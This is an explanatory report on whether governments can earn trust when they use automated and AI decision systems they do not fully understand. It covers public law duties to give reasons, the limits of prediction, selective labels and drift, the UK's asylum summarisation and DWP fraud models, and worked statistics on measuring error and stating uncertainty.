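# Trust in governments' use of AI when the systems are not fully understood

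## Trust, trustworthiness and automated decisions in government

Public bodies in many countries use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, who gets a visa and which tax returns to inspect. This is usually called automated decision-making. The term covers everything from a short list of fixed rules to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, including systems that do a substantial part of the work and leave the last step to an official. Trust becomes an issue because the agencies that run these systems often do not know how frequently the systems make mistakes, or why, and must still justify the results to the people affected.

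The law has not adapted to automated decisions by government. In its *14th Programme of Law Reform* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, called this arguably the most significant current challenge in public law. It pointed out that public law developed to hold human officials to account. It is not even settled whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. Judicial review, the procedure by which courts test the lawfulness of official acts, is poorly suited to automated decisions. New Zealand's justice minister ordered a similar review in April 2026, and the New Zealand Law Commission noted in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) that the country had no overarching law, standards or guidance on such decisions.

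### Why the state owes people reasons

An administrative decision is one that a public body makes, under legal powers, about a particular person or organisation. Examples in the Council of Europe's handbook of administrative law, *The Administration and You* (2024), include decisions on permission to build, a place at a local school, public housing and a passport application. Some of these decisions leave the official no choice, such as whether an applicant has reached pension age. Others involve discretion, meaning the law allows several outcomes and the authority picks the one it considers most appropriate.

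A shop that turns a customer away loses a sale and the customer can go to another shop, but someone who is refused a passport has no other passport office to apply to. Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* that governments can also tax, penalise and imprison people, and that they hold sensitive information about them that no business could demand. People who cannot go elsewhere can only object to a decision, which is very hard to do without knowing the grounds for it.

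Courts also need to know the grounds for a decision. The Council of Europe gives the example of a village mayor who refuses a licence for a bar because the mayor owns the competing bar. Another mayor might lawfully refuse the same licence on grounds such as public safety. The two refusals look identical from outside, and only the reason distinguishes the abuse of power from its proper use. An authority that cannot say why it decided as it did therefore cannot show that it acted within its powers.

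This duty still applies when authorities use software. Nobody can hold a machine to account, so the Council of Europe holds that authorities should treat a decision made through an algorithm exactly as if an official had made it. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compared how different legal systems would handle two hypothetical cases, a fully automated welfare decision and a partly automated licensing procedure. Automation threatened the right to be heard, the right to adequate reasons and meaningful human oversight. The legal systems increasingly accepted AI for efficiency, but all still required these guarantees. Hypothetical cases can show what the law requires, but not how agencies behave.

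### Fixed rules, learned predictions and language models

The difficulty of giving reasons for a decision depends a good deal on the kind of software. In the simplest kind, people write the rules and the program applies them. For example, it might grant a pension to any applicant who is over a certain age and has paid contributions for enough years. An official can read the rule and trace any result back to it, so the system is easy to explain, but the rule can still be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients, used simple arithmetic and became a notorious failure.

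In learned prediction, a program derives the rule instead of a person writing it. Developers give the program records of past cases with known outcomes, and it finds combinations of features that went with those outcomes. Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes in the Australian state of New South Wales, uses such a model to estimate how closely each debtor resembles people the agency already knows to be vulnerable. Because the model can only estimate resemblance, a high score means that people with similar records were often vulnerable, and the person scored may be an exception.

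Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) write in *Support for AI in Public Administration* that these models can handle complex problems, sometimes better than trained experts, but that it is difficult to explain why they produce a particular output. Publishing the source code does not by itself solve this, because the code mostly describes how the program learned, while what it learned may be stored in thousands or millions of numbers. Some models also keep learning after an agency starts using them. Smith and colleagues see this as conflicting with the expectation that public decisions be consistent and defensible, since the same facts could produce a different result a few months later.

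Language models, the newest of these systems, learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text in response to a request. Agencies use them to draft letters, summarise files or answer questions. The UK Home Office has tried one that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and another that finds and summarises policy information about the countries people have fled. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the interview summaries took 23 minutes less on average to get through a transcript than a comparison group, a reduction of about a third.

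But technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation found no sign that the tool changed the quality of decisions, but that finding applies only to summaries that had passed this check, and the pilot was too small to test for differences across all groups of applicants.

Both tools are now in use. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing by a digital rights campaigner and a university researcher, argues that this could be unlawful. Part of their concern is that the tools write new text, whereas a search engine retrieves existing passages. Asked about faulty summaries, the minister responsible, Norris (2026), replied in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that officials cannot use the summarising tool to decide a claim. That is a real limit on the tool, but a summary could still leave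 out the detail that decides a claim, and an official might never check the original document.

### Names for the mistakes

Systems that sort cases can make two kinds of error. Suppose an agency uses a model to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. An honest claim that the model flags is a false positive, and a fraudulent claim that it misses is a false negative.

Who is harmed by each kind of error depends on what the system is for. In fraud detection, a false positive harms an honest person, who may be investigated or lose income, while a false negative costs the government money. When the system is meant to find vulnerable debtors and spare them, a false negative harms an individual because the agency misses someone it meant to protect.

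The base rate is the share of all cases that have the feature the system looks for, here the share of claims that are fraudulent. It affects the results more than most people expect. If fraud is rare, honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones, so a model that wrongly flags only a small fraction of honest people can still produce a list made up largely of honest people. If an agency publishes its model's error rate without the base rate, the public learns little about how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent.

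These words fit language models less well because a summary, unlike a yes-or-no answer, can omit, distort or invent facts. Someone has to compare it with the original to find these errors.

### Trust and what deserves it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) provides the standard definition of trust in research on organisations. It defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The paper uses vulnerability to distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. People can cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, or when someone would punish cheating. Predictability is not enough for trust either, because sensible employees will not risk bringing bad news to a boss who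 always punishes them for it.

The public gives trust, and a government is trustworthy when it has the qualities that make that trust well placed. Researchers usually list these qualities as ability, benevolence and integrity, which Smith and colleagues apply to governments that use AI. Ability means delivering services competently, including through systems that work reliably and produce accurate output. Benevolence means caring about people's interests, treating them fairly and keeping harm from the government's systems to a minimum. Integrity means being honest, open and accountable, and keeping to the law and to one's commitments.

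The philosopher Karen Jones, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, among which Jones counted firms and government bodies. On that view, a claimant may rely on a fraud model as one relies on a bridge, but places trust in the government agency that chose the model, was responsible for testing it and acts on its output. This distinction is useful because talk of "trust in AI" tends to leave out the agency.

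In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", which means placing more trust in those who are trustworthy and refusing it to everyone else. She thinks that increasing public trust, which governments often say they want to do, is the wrong aim. People who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have been better off with less trust.

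In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on audit, O'Neill argues that trust has value for the person who gives it only when the recipient deserves it. Institutions can't produce trust directly, because it is for others to give. To place trust well, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand, in a form they can use. Opinion polls don't supply this evidence because they record attitudes, and people can distrust the trustworthy or believe crooks. Extensive reporting doesn't help either if only specialists can understand it. O'Neill notes that polls showed falling trust during decades of growing accountability in public life, and suspects that much of this accountability gave ordinary people nothing they could use to judge whom to trust.

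That last observation is weaker than the rest. In the Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) doubted that polls showed any real fall in trust, since people go on using the services they say they distrust. If the polls are poor evidence of a decline, they are also poor evidence that accountability caused one or failed to stop it. The main argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on which way the polls are moving. O'Neill also argues that where people have no choice, what they do is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. This bears directly on government. People who file claims through an automated system because they need the money haven't shown whether they trust it.

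### What people expect

The largest recent survey on the subject comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It covered 33 member countries, mostly between September and November 2025 and mostly through online panels filled by quota (OECD, *Drivers of trust over time*, 2026). Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI in the future would meet each of six expectations. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts answers of 6 or higher as confident.

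| Expectation of government agencies using AI | Confident, OECD average |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The largest group of respondents by far, 35%, were confident in none of the six items. Another 22% were confident in five or six. People expect somewhat more from government AI in convenience and cost than in fairness or openness, though no item had the confidence of half the respondents.

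The 35% whom the OECD labels "very skeptical" are not necessarily opponents, since the label covers anyone who was confident in nothing, including a person who chose the midpoint every time. "Don't know" answers made up 9 to 11% of responses across the items, and together with neutral answers they reached 25%. The question also concerned what agencies could do in future, so the answers are not judgments of any system now in use.

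Trust in government does not simply carry over to its use of AI. Individuals who trust their government tend to be more positive about its use of AI, and Pickering and colleagues found the same in Britain and Japan, where support also dropped when the task was complex or called for discretion. The link does not hold consistently between countries. Iceland and Norway are among the eight OECD countries in the survey where a majority trusts the national government, yet in both, more than 40% of people had no confidence in any of the six expectations. People in Switzerland and Korea, where trust is also high, were notably more positive. Perhaps some publics that think well of their government judge its use of AI separately, roughly as O'Neill would recommend, though the survey can't show whether their judgments are correct.

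### Showing ability without full knowledge

An agency that takes O'Neill's argument seriously has to offer evidence that it is trustworthy, but its ability is difficult to demonstrate. The agency must know how often a system's output is wrong to show that the system is accurate, and whom the errors affect to show that it treats people fairly. Many agencies know neither precisely, and when they use learned predictions or language models, they may also be unable to say what produced a given result.

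Trust is still possible. O'Neill points out that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete. An agency can show integrity by saying truthfully what it has tested and what it hasn't. Smith and colleagues treat trust in an AI service as resting on the technical system, the organisation that runs it and the rules around both. An agency might also show ability by detecting a model's errors and correcting them before they do harm, even if it can't explain the model.

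It is difficult to say how far that kind of competence can substitute for understanding. It may be enough to justify using a system to decide which files an official opens first. It is less clearly enough when the agency refuses someone an income, because that person is owed the reason for the refusal, and a low error rate across thousands of other cases doesn't explain why they were refused.

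## What an agency cannot know about its own system

An agency could close some of the gaps in its knowledge within weeks by running a test it has never run. Other gaps would take better records, or records on many more people. Some would remain however much the agency spent, because the events that determine the outcome of a case haven't happened yet when the system scores it. An agency has to know which kind of gap it faces to describe its uncertainty truthfully, because "We are collecting more data" is misleading when more data wouldn't close the gap.

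### Futures that are hard to predict

Many public systems predict outcomes, such as whether a defendant will turn up for trial or a child will come to harm. The best-known test of how well anyone can do this is the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020).

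The contest drew on a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 pieces of information on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. For half the families they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted or gone short of essentials, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. They had to predict those outcomes for families whose results the organisers had withheld. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

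The organisers scored entries by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everybody. A score of 0 means the model did no better than that guess, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three of them describing the mother at the child's birth, did almost as well. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were largest for the families that experienced the event, which are often the ones an agency most wants to find.

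For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to learn why prediction had failed. They split prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error arises because people with identical recorded data still have different outcomes, and it is the average squared distance of those outcomes from the group's mean. Learning error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and that mean.

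The case of a boy called Charles shows how irreducible error arises. He attended school online, and in the one term whose grades the survey recorded, he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the best model had predicted 3.15. Nothing recorded when he was 9 could have shown that he would be working there. In another case, the information existed but the survey captured it too crudely. A girl called Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four possible answers, when it involved physical fights and calls to the police.

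Collecting records on more people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. An agency can reduce irreducible error by collecting more facts about each person, but this can increase learning error, because the possible combinations of facts soon outnumber any population. Even if all 12,942 items had been yes-or-no questions, there would have been more possible combinations of answers than atoms in the universe.

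Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that people call outcomes unpredictable too loosely. An outcome is hard to predict only from a given set of information, they say, and nobody can show that it would stay hard to predict from a different set. Lundberg and colleagues' definition already allows for this, since changing the recorded facts changes the irreducible error. But an agency should still word its claims accordingly, because it can support the claim that its records don't allow a good prediction, but not the claim that no records would.

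The contest is nine years old, and methods have changed since. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average, though the R² for household income reached 0.53. They left out the newest methods, so their result mostly shows that the six original outcomes weren't an unlucky choice.

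A Dutch contest in 2024 tested newer methods, with 147 researchers trying to predict who would have a child within three years. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* that some teams had government records on the whole population. The best model built on those records was right about 55% of the people it predicted would have a child, and it missed 36% of those who had one. A language model and another network trained on life histories scored slightly below an older method based on decision trees. Adding records beyond about 100,000 people did little to improve the predictions.

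The organisers also simulated luck in conception and pregnancy, and the best models were well below the accuracy that this luck alone would allow. Missing information, weak methods and other kinds of chance could all explain the remaining gap, but nobody knows in what proportions. Asking people directly was one way to get better information. In a separate survey, a model that used only respondents' stated plans for children came fairly close to the best model, which used all the available data. When the organisers tested the best models from both halves of the contest on the same people, the one trained on millions of official records did slightly worse than the one trained on about a thousand survey respondents. This is a problem for agencies, which usually have the records but haven't asked people whether they plan to have children.

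In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany to predict the next event in a life. It predicted the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best older method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%. The newer model therefore improved much more at predicting the timing of events than their type.

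None of these studies measured a government system. Agencies often predict outcomes weeks or months ahead, and Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to be higher over such periods than over the six years in their data. An agency whose model predicts far ahead in a person's life has good reason to expect large errors that no supplier can remove. It still has to measure those errors, because their size can't be worked out from the contests.

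### Outcomes that nobody observes

Fraud detection is easier in one respect, because whether a claim is false is a fact about the present that an investigator can often establish. But investigators examine only some claims, so the agency doesn't learn whether the rest are false. Unless it takes care, it will then record the unexamined claims as honest.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the example of bail. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can't miss the trial, so nobody finds out whether that person would have come if released. More generally, D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

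Suppose an agency checks 20% of claims and finds that its model was wrong about a tenth of them. The model could be wrong about none of the unchecked claims or all of them, so its error rate over all claims could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. To narrow that range without checking more claims, the agency has to assume something about the unchecked ones. The usual assumption is that, among claims with the same recorded features, the checked ones are no different from the unchecked ones. This assumption fails if officials choose which claims to check based on hunches they never record.

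Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that the European Union's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk systems, but an assessment that uses only the observed outcomes may get that accuracy wrong. They also show that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, an agency can sometimes prove that a different rule would be more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. The agency can then know that it should replace its system without knowing how often the system is wrong.

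Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has had this problem for years. It uses a machine learning model to flag risky requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, were paid in 2024–25. In a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), the department's most senior official explained that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of requests is fraudulent. It instead infers the amount of fraud from wider fraud statistics, and its estimate for the year was £0 to £60 million, or up to about 7.5% of the money advanced. The estimate for 2021–22 was £20 million to £85 million. The two ranges overlap, so they don't show on their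 own that fraud fell.

DWP compares officials' decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on a stratified random sample, and reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying risk than random selection. This is useful evidence that the model does better than chance, but a ratio can't show how much fraud the model misses.

The agency is the body best placed to reduce this kind of ignorance, which it could do by checking some cases at random. However, not every check would be ethical. A benefits office can inspect the documents of randomly chosen claimants, though this will inconvenience honest people, but a court can't release defendants it believes to be dangerous just to test whether its risk model was right about them.

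### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right about 90% of people. The models agree about everyone if they are wrong about the same people, but they disagree about 20% of the population if their errors don't overlap at all. Overall accuracy gives the developer no reason to prefer either model. For the people in that 20%, the result depends on which model the developer kept, and that can depend on the random numbers used to start training.

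Models in the research contests disagreed less than this arithmetic allows. Salganik and colleagues found that for every outcome, even the two entries furthest apart were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. In the Dutch contest, the five best models built on official records all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. Some leading models were right about people that others got wrong, but combining the models didn't improve the results.

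That is only partly reassuring. Agreement between models is not evidence that they are right, as the 21% shows, so an agency gains little by having a second model confirm the first. The Fragile Families comparison also concerned scores, whereas agencies usually act on a cut-off. Two models can give someone almost the same score, yet one score can lead to payment and the other to investigation.

An agency could find out quite cheaply how many people this affects in a given government system. The developer trains the model again several times, with different starting numbers or slightly different samples of the same data, and counts the people whose result changes. If a supplier built the model, the agency may need a contract that requires the supplier to do this. The test identifies the people whose results the agency can't honestly present as required by their records, though it doesn't show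 which version of the model was right about a particular person.

### Records that stand in for the truth

A model learns to predict the outcome its developers chose, which is rarely what the agency cares about. Fraud records, for example, include only the fraud that somebody found. If inspectors spent ten years visiting one district more than others, a model trained on their findings will rate people in that district as riskier, even if people elsewhere cheat just as much. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* mentions the use of spending on a patient's care as a measure of how much care the patient needs. Someone who is ill but can't get to a doctor costs very little, so they look healthy by that measure.

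DWP's assessment makes the substitution when it measures success, because it counts a flagged request as a correct referral if an official then refused payment. As a sensible precaution, the official sees no risk score and doesn't know that the model picked the case, so the refusal isn't simply deference to the model. But officials make mistakes. If an honest applicant couldn't produce a document and the official turned the request down, the assessment would credit the model with catching a fraud.

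Gathering more of the same records doesn't help, and can make things worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should use all the data they have, because training will discard whatever carries no signal. That reasoning holds only if the recorded outcome is the right one. If postcode predicts where inspectors went, including it will make the model fit the inspection records better but may make it less accurate. The agency's tests would still show an improvement, because they use the same records.

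Statistical analysis of those records can't settle the matter either, because biased outcome records are impossible to detect from observational data alone, according to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. If one group has more recorded fraud, the group may commit more fraud or inspectors may have checked it more closely, and the figures would be the same. Finding out takes a separate study, such as one in which experienced officials decide a sample of old cases again without seeing the first decision. Claimants, their advisers and the officials who hear appeals may know more than the data team about how records go wrong, because they see the cases that were recorded incorrectly.

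### Changes after training

A model reflects the period its training data came from, but conditions change. A recession brings in applicants with long work histories, who used to be rare. A new income limit immediately changes which claims contain an error. People who cheat learn what attracts attention and avoid it.

Research contests leave out most of the conditions a working system faces. Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on a single group of children, with every outcome measured at the same age. A working system has to predict outcomes in a later period, when patterns in the earlier data may no longer hold. Cantrell and colleagues conclude that even their low scores may be higher than the same models would achieve in use.

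An agency can see from application forms within days that its applicants have changed. It is much harder to notice that the same answers no longer predict the same outcomes, for example that a recent change of address no longer has anything to do with fraud. The agency can detect this only once it learns the outcomes, and it learns them only for the cases officials checked. An agency that makes few random checks can therefore use a model for a long time without any sign that it is becoming less accurate.

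DWP found that the model flagged some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, yet officials refused a smaller share of the flagged requests from these groups. The department concluded that the model wasn't working as effectively as expected for them and said it would retrain it. Drift may be the cause, or the model may never have suited these groups. Retraining fits a model to newer records but doesn't correct errors in them. If most of those records come from cases the old model selected, the new model will also learn most about those kinds of cases.

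Agencies have one advantage over outside experts because they usually know about rule changes months ahead and can plan a new test for the day the rules take effect. They cannot, however, use past data to foresee a shock that has no precedent.

### Language models

Everything so far also applies to language models, which add further uncertainties. A conventional fraud model receives the same fields for every claim. A language model receives a request in ordinary words, and two officials who word the same question differently can get different answers about the same file. One official who asks the same question twice can also get different answers, because many of these systems choose their words partly by chance. An agency can test for this by wording each question twenty different ways, but it can't try every wording its staff will use. Such a test can estimate how often answers vary, but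 it can't guarantee any single answer.

Many agencies also rent their language models. The supplier may replace the model or change the hidden instructions that go with it, and the agency's test results then describe a product it no longer uses. In the Home Office pilot, specialists threw out 9% of the asylum interview summaries, but that figure applies to the version used in the pilot. A later version might do better or worse, and the agency can only find out by checking its summaries again. The supplier knows when it has changed something, but not how the change affects summaries of asylum interviews. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of updates would remove much of this uncertainty, so agencies have little excuse for it.

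Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat this as a problem of delegation. Governments hand tasks to systems that their own administrators find difficult to inspect, often on terms that suppliers set. Once the system has replaced the people who used to do the work, taking the task back gets harder. One can add that, by replacing these people, an agency also makes it harder for itself to tell whether the system is doing the task well, even if the software stays the same, because the staff who would have spotted a bad summary have left.

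The makers of these models know more about them than their customers do, but they can't fully explain them either. Wuttke and colleagues note that developers may understand the goals they set for a system without always understanding in detail how it behaves in new situations. A welfare office that asks its supplier why the model left a particular sentence out of a summary shouldn't expect a full answer.

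### What nobody has thought to test

DWP could examine only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. It had asked claimants about others, but the questions were optional, and fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged gave a usable answer. The department therefore doesn't know whether the model treats people differently by race or disability, and it can't look at combinations such as older disabled women. It has disclosed this gap, which better response rates would narrow.

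A report cannot include a question that nobody thought to ask. More data won't help, because nobody knows what to look for in it, and a long list of passed tests can make the omission harder to notice. Interviews by Lundberg and colleagues suggest one way to find such questions. The team sought out children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and the lead interviewer knew neither the prediction nor the result. The team heard about an elderly neighbour who got a girl ready for school while her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activity, and about a landlord who built a gym in the basement for a tenant's son.

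The interviews revealed things that nearly 13,000 variables had missed, though they did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have fixed the predictions. An agency could also interview the people its system got most badly wrong. This would take some staff time, and the agency could only interview people whose cases somebody had already found to be wrong.

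## Measuring error and stating how uncertain the measurement is

Complaints and appeals alert an agency to some of a system's mistakes, but they can't show how common mistakes are. To find that out, the agency has to select cases to check and count the errors in them.

### Why "95% accurate" can mislead

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of the claims are fraudulent. A model flags 70% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

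| | Fraudulent | Honest | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 4,900 | 6,300 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 93,100 | 93,700 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the feature the system looks for. Here it is 1,400 ÷ 6,300, or 22%, so nearly four out of five people on the list are honest. Yet the supplier could truthfully describe the model as about 95% accurate, because it sorts 94,500 of the 100,000 claims correctly. Almost all of those are honest claims that it did not flag. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate, even though it would find no fraud.

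The general formula is:

precision = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, and f is the share of honest claims that it flags. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same model's precision would be 61%. At 0.5%, it would be under 7%. An agency therefore can't rely on a precision figure from another country or another benefit, even if the software is identical.

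Working in odds is sometimes easier. The odds that a flagged claim is fraudulent equal the odds for any claim multiplied by s ÷ f. In the example, odds of 2 to 98 multiplied by 14 give 2 to 7, which is the same 22% probability.

Whether 22% is good enough depends on what the agency does to the people it flags. If an official spends ten minutes reading each file, the 4,900 false positives take up some staff time. If the agency stops payments until it has investigated, 4,900 honest households go without money.

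### Finding the missed cases

An agency that investigates every flagged claim can calculate its model's precision, provided the investigators are right. But it can't calculate the base rate or the share of fraud that the model catches, because the 600 fraudulent claims that the model missed are among 93,700 claims that nobody examined.

To estimate how much the model misses without making assumptions about the unexamined claims, officials have to check a random sample of unflagged claims in the same way as they check flagged ones. If staff choose the claims themselves, they will tend to pick suspicious ones, and the estimate will be too high. Investigators also shouldn't know which claims the model flagged, since they might search those harder.

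The agency then has to weight the results. Suppose it checks 500 flagged and 500 unflagged claims. It should find about 111 frauds in the first group and 3 in the second. Simply adding the groups together gives a fraud rate of 11%, more than five times the true rate, because flagged claims make up half of the sample but only 6.3% of all claims. The correct calculation is:

base rate = (share flagged × fraud rate among flagged) + (share unflagged × fraud rate among unflagged)

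That is 6.3% × 22.2% plus 93.7% × 0.64%, which comes to 2%.

### How much a sample can show

By chance, a sample of 500 unflagged claims might easily contain one fraud or six instead of three. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated from the sample. If many samples were drawn in the same way and a 95% interval calculated from each, about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true rate of fraud among unflagged claims.

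Suppose an agency checks 500 randomly chosen decisions and finds 10 errors. The error rate in the sample, p, is 2%. A good method for the interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 1.1% to 3.6%. If an agency reports only "2%", readers can't tell that the true error rate could be nearly twice as high.

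Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it works badly when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, the interval runs from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the system is perfect. In that case, the upper limit should be the highest true error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no errors. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the true rate p gives a limit of roughly 3 ÷ n. Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore still allows an error rate of about 1%, or 1,000 wrong decisions in every 100,000.

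For the fraud model, finding 3 frauds among 500 unflagged claims gives an interval of about 0.2% to 1.7% for the fraud rate among unflagged claims. Across all the unflagged claims, that is between 190 and 1,640 missed frauds, so the model could be catching between 46% and 88% of all fraud. Checking 5,000 claims and finding 32 frauds would narrow that last range to between 62% and 77%. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many checks.

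Nearly all of the 5,000 people checked would be honest, so the checks would intrude on about as many honest people as the model wrongly flags. An agency can reasonably decide that the added precision doesn't justify this intrusion, but it should then publish the wide interval.

A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from checking a random sample of cases instead of all of them. It does not account for investigators misjudging cases or for changes since the agency took the sample. Anyone who publishes an error rate should therefore also state the sample size, when and how the sample was taken, and who decided what counted as an error.

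### Error by group

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If a group makes up 10% of claimants, a random sample of 500 will include about 50 of its members. Even if the sample shows no errors among them, the group's true error rate could still be about 6%. The agency needs to draw extra cases from small groups and correct for this when it calculates the overall rate. It should also expect some false alarms. If it makes 20 comparisons at the 95% level and there are no real differences, about one will still appear to show a difference.

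The agency must also choose which error to compare across groups. Suppose 4% of claims from one group are fraudulent and 1% from another, and the model flags 70% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones in both. Precision is then 37% in the first group and 12% in the second. The odds formula shows that when s and f are the same for both groups, precision can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags an honest claim.

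An agency could therefore report that its model flags honest people at the same rate in both groups, while a critic reports that flags are wrong far more often in one group, and both would be correct. Where a flag does harm, the share of honest people flagged in each group seems the better figure to report first, because it is an honest claimant's risk of being flagged. It is also harder to obtain, because the agency has to know how many honest people are in each group.

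### Calibration

Many models produce a probability instead of a yes or no. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted event happens. For example, if a fraud model is calibrated, about 30% of the claims it scores at 30% turn out to be fraudulent. To test calibration, an agency groups checked claims by score and compares each group's average score with the share that investigators found to be fraudulent.

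Suppose investigators check 200 claims with scores near 30% and find fraud in 24, a rate of 12% with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 17%. An official who took the scores literally would put the risk at more than twice the estimated rate. The agency can often fix this without retraining the model by converting its scores to corrected ones. It needs the random comparison group here too, because officials would otherwise check hardly any low-scoring claims.

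A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. In the invented example, a model that gave every claim a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't distinguish one claim from another. Calibration can also hold on average but fail for particular groups. A score of 30% might correspond to a true rate of 45% in one group and 15% in another.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

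Some agencies let software decide the cases in which it is confident and pass the rest to officials. Suppose the software decides 80,000 of 100,000 cases and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 800 errors. Officials decide the other 20,000, which are harder, and get 10% wrong, which is 2,000. The combined error rate is 2.8%:

total error = (share decided by software × its error rate) + (share decided by officials × their error rate)

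Suppose an agency's software decides the easier 80% of cases with 99% accuracy, and officials decide the rest and get 10% of them wrong. If the agency announced "99% accuracy", it would be describing only the easier cases. Whether using officials reduces error depends on how the software would have done on the hard cases. If it would have got 15% of them wrong, the officials reduce total error from 3.8% to 2.8%. But if the officials are rushed and get 20% wrong, total error rises to 4.8%, which is worse than using the software alone. The agency therefore has to measure its officials' errors too, on the cases they actually receive.

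The 800 mistakes that the software makes with confidence never reach an official, so the agency can find them only by randomly checking cases the software decided. The agency should also count how often the software passes cases from each group to an official. The software may be least certain about people with short or unusual records, who would then wait longer for a decision.

### How DWP tested its advances model

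Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used several of these methods on its Universal Credit advances model. It published the results in July 2025, after years of refusing to release such analyses. The results cover requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025.

According to DWP's public record of the system, the model gives each request a probability of fraud. The record doesn't compare those probabilities with outcomes. Officials review the high-risk requests and approve or decline them. DWP usually pays the others the same day unless another fraud control flags them. This differs from sending officials the uncertain cases, because the requests they review include the model's most confident predictions of fraud.

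DWP also sends officials a random sample of low-risk requests, which gives it evidence about missed fraud. Currie and Spring analysed 51 freedom of information requests to the department for *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025) and found that officials don't know which cases come from this sample.

To measure effectiveness, DWP combines the low-risk sample "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests. It then divides the fraud rate among high-risk requests by the fraud rate in the combined sample. The result is 2.9, the source of the department's "three times" claim.

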